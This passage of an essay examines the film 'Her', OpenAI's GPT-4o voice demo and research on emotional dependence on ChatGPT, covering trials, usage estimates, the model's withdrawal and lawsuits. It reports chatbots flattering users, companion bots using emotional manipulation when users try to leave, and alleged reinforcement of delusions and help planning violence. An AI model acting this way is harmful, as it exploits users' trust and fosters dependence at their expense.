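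Murati had told NPR in May 2024 that the technology was "not based on the movie or a sci-fi story". Her account and Hao's can both be right, since Altman may have mentioned the film for ten years to explain what he wanted while his engineers rebuilt Voice Mode for purely technical reasons. Still, Hao's account deserves more weight on what Altman used to say, because Murati was speaking for a company suspected of copying a film and Hao wasn't.

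Film Stories goes much further than Hao, saying that Altman sees "Her" as an advertisement for an assistant, confidante and erotic partner that would spare its users from dealing with other people. None of his quoted remarks supports the claim that he wants to spare users from other people. His remarks suggest that he wants an assistant people talk to, and his offer to Johansson suggests that he wants it to be likeable.

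### The Torment Nexus

Many critics saw the episode as an example of a pattern already known as the Torment Nexus. The name comes from a joke that Alex Blechman, a writer for the satirical paper The Onion (Ingram, *Welcome to The Torment Nexus*), posted on Twitter on 8 November 2021 (Know Your Meme, *What Is 'Torment Nexus?'*, 2022). About two weeks earlier, Facebook's parent company had announced its plans for a virtual world called the metaverse. In the joke, a science fiction author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company then proudly announces that it has "at long last" built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel "Don't Create The Torment Nexus".

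The British science fiction writer Charles Stross built an argument on the joke in November 2023. He gave it as a talk in Stuttgart (*Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future*, 2023) and published the text as "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". It begins with a "heartfelt apology" for his own part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs (quoted in Werdmuller, 2023). Stross says that the billionaires read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He later made the case again in Scientific American, where he told technology billionaires to stop trying to build the science fiction of their youth.

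So the image of the road map was in circulation six months before anyone used it against Altman. Stross's version helps OpenAI's critics more than Blechman's does. The author in Blechman's version meant to warn people. Stross says that writers like him are entertainers, who invent a Torment Nexus because it is a good setting for a detective story. On his account, a reader who builds it has made a mistake even if the book contained no warning, because nobody wrote the book as a plan. Since Jonze denied that "Her" was a comment on technology, Stross's complaint suits the film better.

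Davis applied the Torment Nexus joke to OpenAI. He described a type of entrepreneur who sees dystopian fiction as "great pitch material" and is blind to the criticism in it, and compared such people to the robots in the television series "Westworld", who can't perceive anything outside their programming. But he also conceded that "Her" isn't really dystopian, and gave this as the reason Altman likes to invoke it. That weakens his argument more than he admits. If Altman likes the film because it shows a fairly pleasant future with AI, he has read that part of it correctly, and he isn't an example of the entrepreneur Davis describes.

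Davis also thought that nothing in "Her" prepares people for the most likely danger, that companies will use chatbots to exploit their customers' psychological weaknesses and keep them hooked. He may well be right about the danger, but the film didn't warn about it, so a company can't have ignored that warning.

The journalist Annalee Newitz's version of the Torment Nexus fits Altman better. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Torment Nexus*, Newitz says it appears when people focus on a story's gadgets and ignore its point. At Dreamforce, Altman praised only the gadget in "Her". Whether he misread the film depends on what its point is, and viewers have never agreed on one.

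### Does the pattern hold?

The Torment Nexus is a very good joke, but it has an obvious flaw as a theory of how technology companies behave, because people only bring it up when something looks sinister. Know Your Meme's examples from 2022 include a plan by MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, to track its customers' eyes to make sure they watched advertisements, much as in an episode of "Black Mirror". Nobody makes the joke about the Palm Pilot, a pocket organiser of the 1990s, although the designer of its operating system said that the bridge of the Enterprise in "Star Trek" influenced its interface.

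Virk collects several cases like that. The inventor of Apple's QuickTime video player got the idea from an episode in which an android sifts through several streams of video and sound. Jules Verne and H.G. Wells inspired the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth, and also Wernher von Braun, who built the V-2, so a story with no warning can lead to a weapon. To find out whether borrowing from fiction is a bad sign, someone would have to count the dull and useful borrowings as well as the alarming ones, and people who tell the Torment Nexus joke have no reason to do that.

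Even the alarming examples vary. The standard one is Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, whose name comes from Neal Stephenson's dystopian novel "Snow Crash". Virk notes that the company has since tempered its ambitions, and the metaverse has so far been more disappointing than harmful.

The Torment Nexus joke also puts too little blame on authors. The novelist Vajra Chandrasekera, who enjoys the joke, objects that writers who say they were only warning people did "a little bit, mean to make it sound cool". Jonze is open to some of the same criticism. He gave Samantha a lovely voice and put her in a warm, handsome city, so it is not very surprising that an executive who saw the film wanted an assistant like her.

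Jonze got the idea of talking to an AI partly from programmers, who had been working on it for decades by the time Altman praised it. The chatbot that inspired him was a version of ALICE, which had the personality of a young woman and three times won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the program that came closest to passing as human. Virk calls this exchange between invention and fiction the "sci-fi feedback loop" and gives "Her" as one example. The artist Lynn Hershman Leeson claims that Jonze also took from her film "Teknolust" (2002) without credit.

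The interface is weak evidence that OpenAI needed "Her". The day after the GPT-4o demonstration, Google presented Project Astra, a voice assistant that also had a female voice. NPR found it similar to OpenAI's but far less playful and more matter-of-fact. This suggests that a company could arrive at a talking assistant in May 2024 without the film, though one comparison can't prove much and Google may have had technical reasons for the plainer manner. If the film did influence OpenAI's product, the influence is most likely in the laughing, teasing and compliments, which Google left out.

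## Did users come to depend on it? Trials, usage data and court cases

Some ChatGPT users did become emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI's own estimate implies that more than a million people, a very small share of all users, may show signs of this in a given week. The experiments link dependence to a flattering, friend-like manner and, less certainly, to long use. They give little support to the fear, provoked by the demonstration, that a warm human voice would make users dependent.

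### Attachment before the new voice

Samantha Cole, who wrote the 404 Media article on GPT-4o, pointed out that "AI girlfriends" had been around for years and the world hadn't ended. Khoo (2024), in *Five Things the Movie Her Got Wrong, and a Bit Right*, wrote that Replika, a single companion chatbot, had a reported 25 million-plus users. So the existence of devoted GPT-4o users doesn't show that GPT-4o caused their devotion, since some of them would probably have become attached to another chatbot.

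OpenAI also reported possible signs of attachment in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its August 2024 report on the model's risks. The section on emotional reliance described some users in early tests speaking to the model in ways that might indicate they were forming a connection with it. One example, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, was "This is our last day together". OpenAI promised further study, although a tester could have said this as a joke or out of politeness. It thought that speech might increase the risk of emotional reliance, and that a model that remembers details about its user could be both a compelling product and a cause of dependence.

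OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice before it released the new Voice Mode, so subscribers never got the combination demonstrated in May 2024. Every later study concerns other voices or text.

### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

The trial that tests the voice most directly was run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, who randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises it alongside a study of ordinary users. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

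A third of the participants had text only. Another third had a "neutral" voice, which OpenAI had instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, and the rest had an "engaging" voice, livelier than ChatGPT's usual one. The researchers also varied the subject. Some people got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as planning a budget, and some chose their own topics. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive or unhealthy use.

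Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either the engaging or the neutral voice were less lonely and less dependent, and reported less problematic use, than those who used text. People who were dependent at the start improved more with the engaging voice than with text. At long durations, however, people who used the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who used text. Personal conversations left people lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones, and these differences faded with longer use.

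Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time would hide any harm an engaging voice does by making them talk for longer. There is some reason to worry about this, since the group with the engaging voice and no set topic was the most common among the heaviest tenth of users. The trial therefore supports the claim that an hour of speech is no worse than an hour of text, but it is weaker evidence that giving someone the voice is harmless.

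People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, and the heaviest users became more dependent on it. These are correlations. The researchers set a daily minimum but let people choose how much longer to talk, so loneliness may have driven the heavier use. It could also work both ways. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an observational study by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, in which emotional isolation predicted more social use of chatbots, and that use predicted more isolation four months later.

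Participants as a whole were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. The study can't show how much of either change ChatGPT caused, because all nine groups used it.

### Ordinary users

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT when they aren't paid to. Automated classifiers searched more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or the model calling someone by a pet name. Most of the about 6,000 heavy users of the new voice almost never triggered the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

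In an early sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in speech as in text. But they were slightly more common with the old, slower Voice Mode than with the new one. People also choose whether to type or talk, and those with something personal to say may prefer talking. In the trial, where the researchers made that choice, ChatGPT itself gave more emotional cues in text than in either voice. The gap among ordinary users is probably due at least partly to who chooses to talk and why.

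### Trials of a friendlier manner

If the voice isn't the main problem, the friendly manner may be. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied the friendliness of Llama-3.1-70B, a text model. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with joking, professing emotion and taking a personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of that pattern, they made five versions, from cold to gushing. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

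The friendlier versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and increased their desire for AI companionship in future by about the same amount. People at first found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. The friendly versions did not improve people's emotional health or social lives. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

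These effects are small and the conversations were short, but participants were randomly assigned. A moderately friendly model produced the most attachment, and when Kirk and colleagues tested 100 recent models, the typical one from 2025 was fairly close to that level of friendliness.

Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with and flattering its user, has been tested in the same way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their real social lives, and by the end they were almost as likely to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. Most people who could choose a style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

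The best evidence on what ChatGPT displaces comes from an experiment in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to make an average person less lonely than 54 people in a hundred instead of 50. They also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended.

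Hardly any of these people were like Theodore in *Her*. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked family for recipes or colleagues for ideas. This suggests that a chatbot can make people a little lonelier, even if they don't fall in love with it, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone they know. The result is uncertain, though, because participants knew which group they were in and a fifth dropped out before the end, with more of the dropouts coming from the one-day group.

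Other experiments have found more benefit from chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness for up to a week, more than keeping a journal or watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a human peer worked better than a chatbot. A lonely person may therefore feel better after an evening with a chatbot but be no better off after a month of such evenings, as Kirk and colleagues found.

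### How many people?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The company looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

OpenAI's October post did not say how many people its 0.15% figure for attachment represented. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million. The total was probably lower in October. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) used a different 0.15% from the October post, the share of users whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.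 Because the two percentages are equal, its count of over one million also applies to attachment, and a fair estimate is between one million and 1.35 million people.

The true number could be quite different, because a very rare condition is hard to count. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, about two-thirds of the people it counted would be mistakes. The system also misses some people, and a one-week count leaves out anyone who showed signs of trouble only in other weeks. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change substantially. The estimate also didn't separate speech from text, and by then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model.

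OpenAI had clinicians review answers from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 in 507 difficult conversations with users who showed emotional reliance. GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI was grading its own products, and its only obvious reason to make GPT-4o look bad was that it was trying to move users off that model.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, this caused the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within about a week. Altman admitted that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout", but said that only a very small percentage of people had relationships with a model. When asked, he said he had felt "not an ounce" of grief for GPT-4o himself.

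Some users became attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) takes its title from one user's plea and collects others. One person said of Rui, a companion who existed only in GPT-4o, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that using a new model was like meeting a new person. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and described its successors as "cold" and "soulless". Posts from a campaign to save a model are good evidence that some people had such feelings, but they can't show how common those feelings were.

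The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that it did. Business and education customers could keep it inside customised chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates the model's following, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, so most users couldn't choose it.

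The loss of the companions is the part of "Her" that came closest to happening. Like Theodore and Amy, GPT-4o's users all lost their companions at once and had no say in it. The companions in the film chose to leave, but GPT-4o was withdrawn by OpenAI as a product decision. Its users, unlike Theodore, therefore had somebody to complain to, and their complaints worked the first time OpenAI withdrew the model.

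### The lawsuits

The claims in the court cases are much graver than those in the trials. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced seven suits in California on 6 November 2025. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out without proper testing, and that the model isolated people from those around them and in some cases facilitated their deaths. A court later combined a number of such cases into one proceeding. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

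On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally as a defendant and, according to Top Class Actions (2026), alleges that ChatGPT encourages emotional dependence by acting as a friend or confidant.

On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break.

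These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them yet. A court may find that ChatGPT contributed to one person's death even if it does most users no harm. The trials measured average effects, such as a small one on loneliness, which can't establish what happened to any particular person.

The published accounts of the suits don't distinguish between typed and spoken conversations. The behaviour they describe, such as agreeing with a deluded user, is possible in both. If the states win, they will have shown that a chatbot can be dangerous as a companion, but probably not that a voice like Samantha's caused the danger.

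### The company that "Her" leaves out

Khoo complained that money and corporate interests are almost absent from the film. Its characters don't pay a subscription for Samantha, so they don't worry that a company will take her away. The events of August 2025 support his complaint. But he also assured readers that personal AIs "will never disappear", because companies earn subscription revenue from them, and GPT-4o disappeared twice. Khoo could fairly answer that ChatGPT itself remained available and OpenAI continued to charge for it.

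The Quartz essay blames the business model for the lack of a real Samantha, calling a companion that lets its user go "a product missing out on revenue". It cites Harvard Business School research in which companion chatbots used emotional manipulation in more than 37% of conversations where users tried to leave. Because the research covered companion chatbots, the figure doesn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT, whose record on sycophancy is a better test.

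In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become too agreeable and withdrew the update responsible within days. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint quotes the admission. Benzinga's *Florida takes OpenAI to court, claims ChatGPT endangers users* reports that the state also alleges that OpenAI has a motive to affirm users, since this deepens their dependence and brings the company more paid use, more training material and a higher valuation.

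This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI planning it. Companies usually train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a relationship-seeking model is most appealing in a single conversation. Most people in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred to be flattered. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings will tend to produce one that flatters users, even if nobody who works there wants that.

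OpenAI's next actions are harder to reconcile with Quartz's argument. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. A company that cared only about keeping people hooked would probably not have replaced the model they were hooked on. But OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and when it finally retired the model, it said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth.
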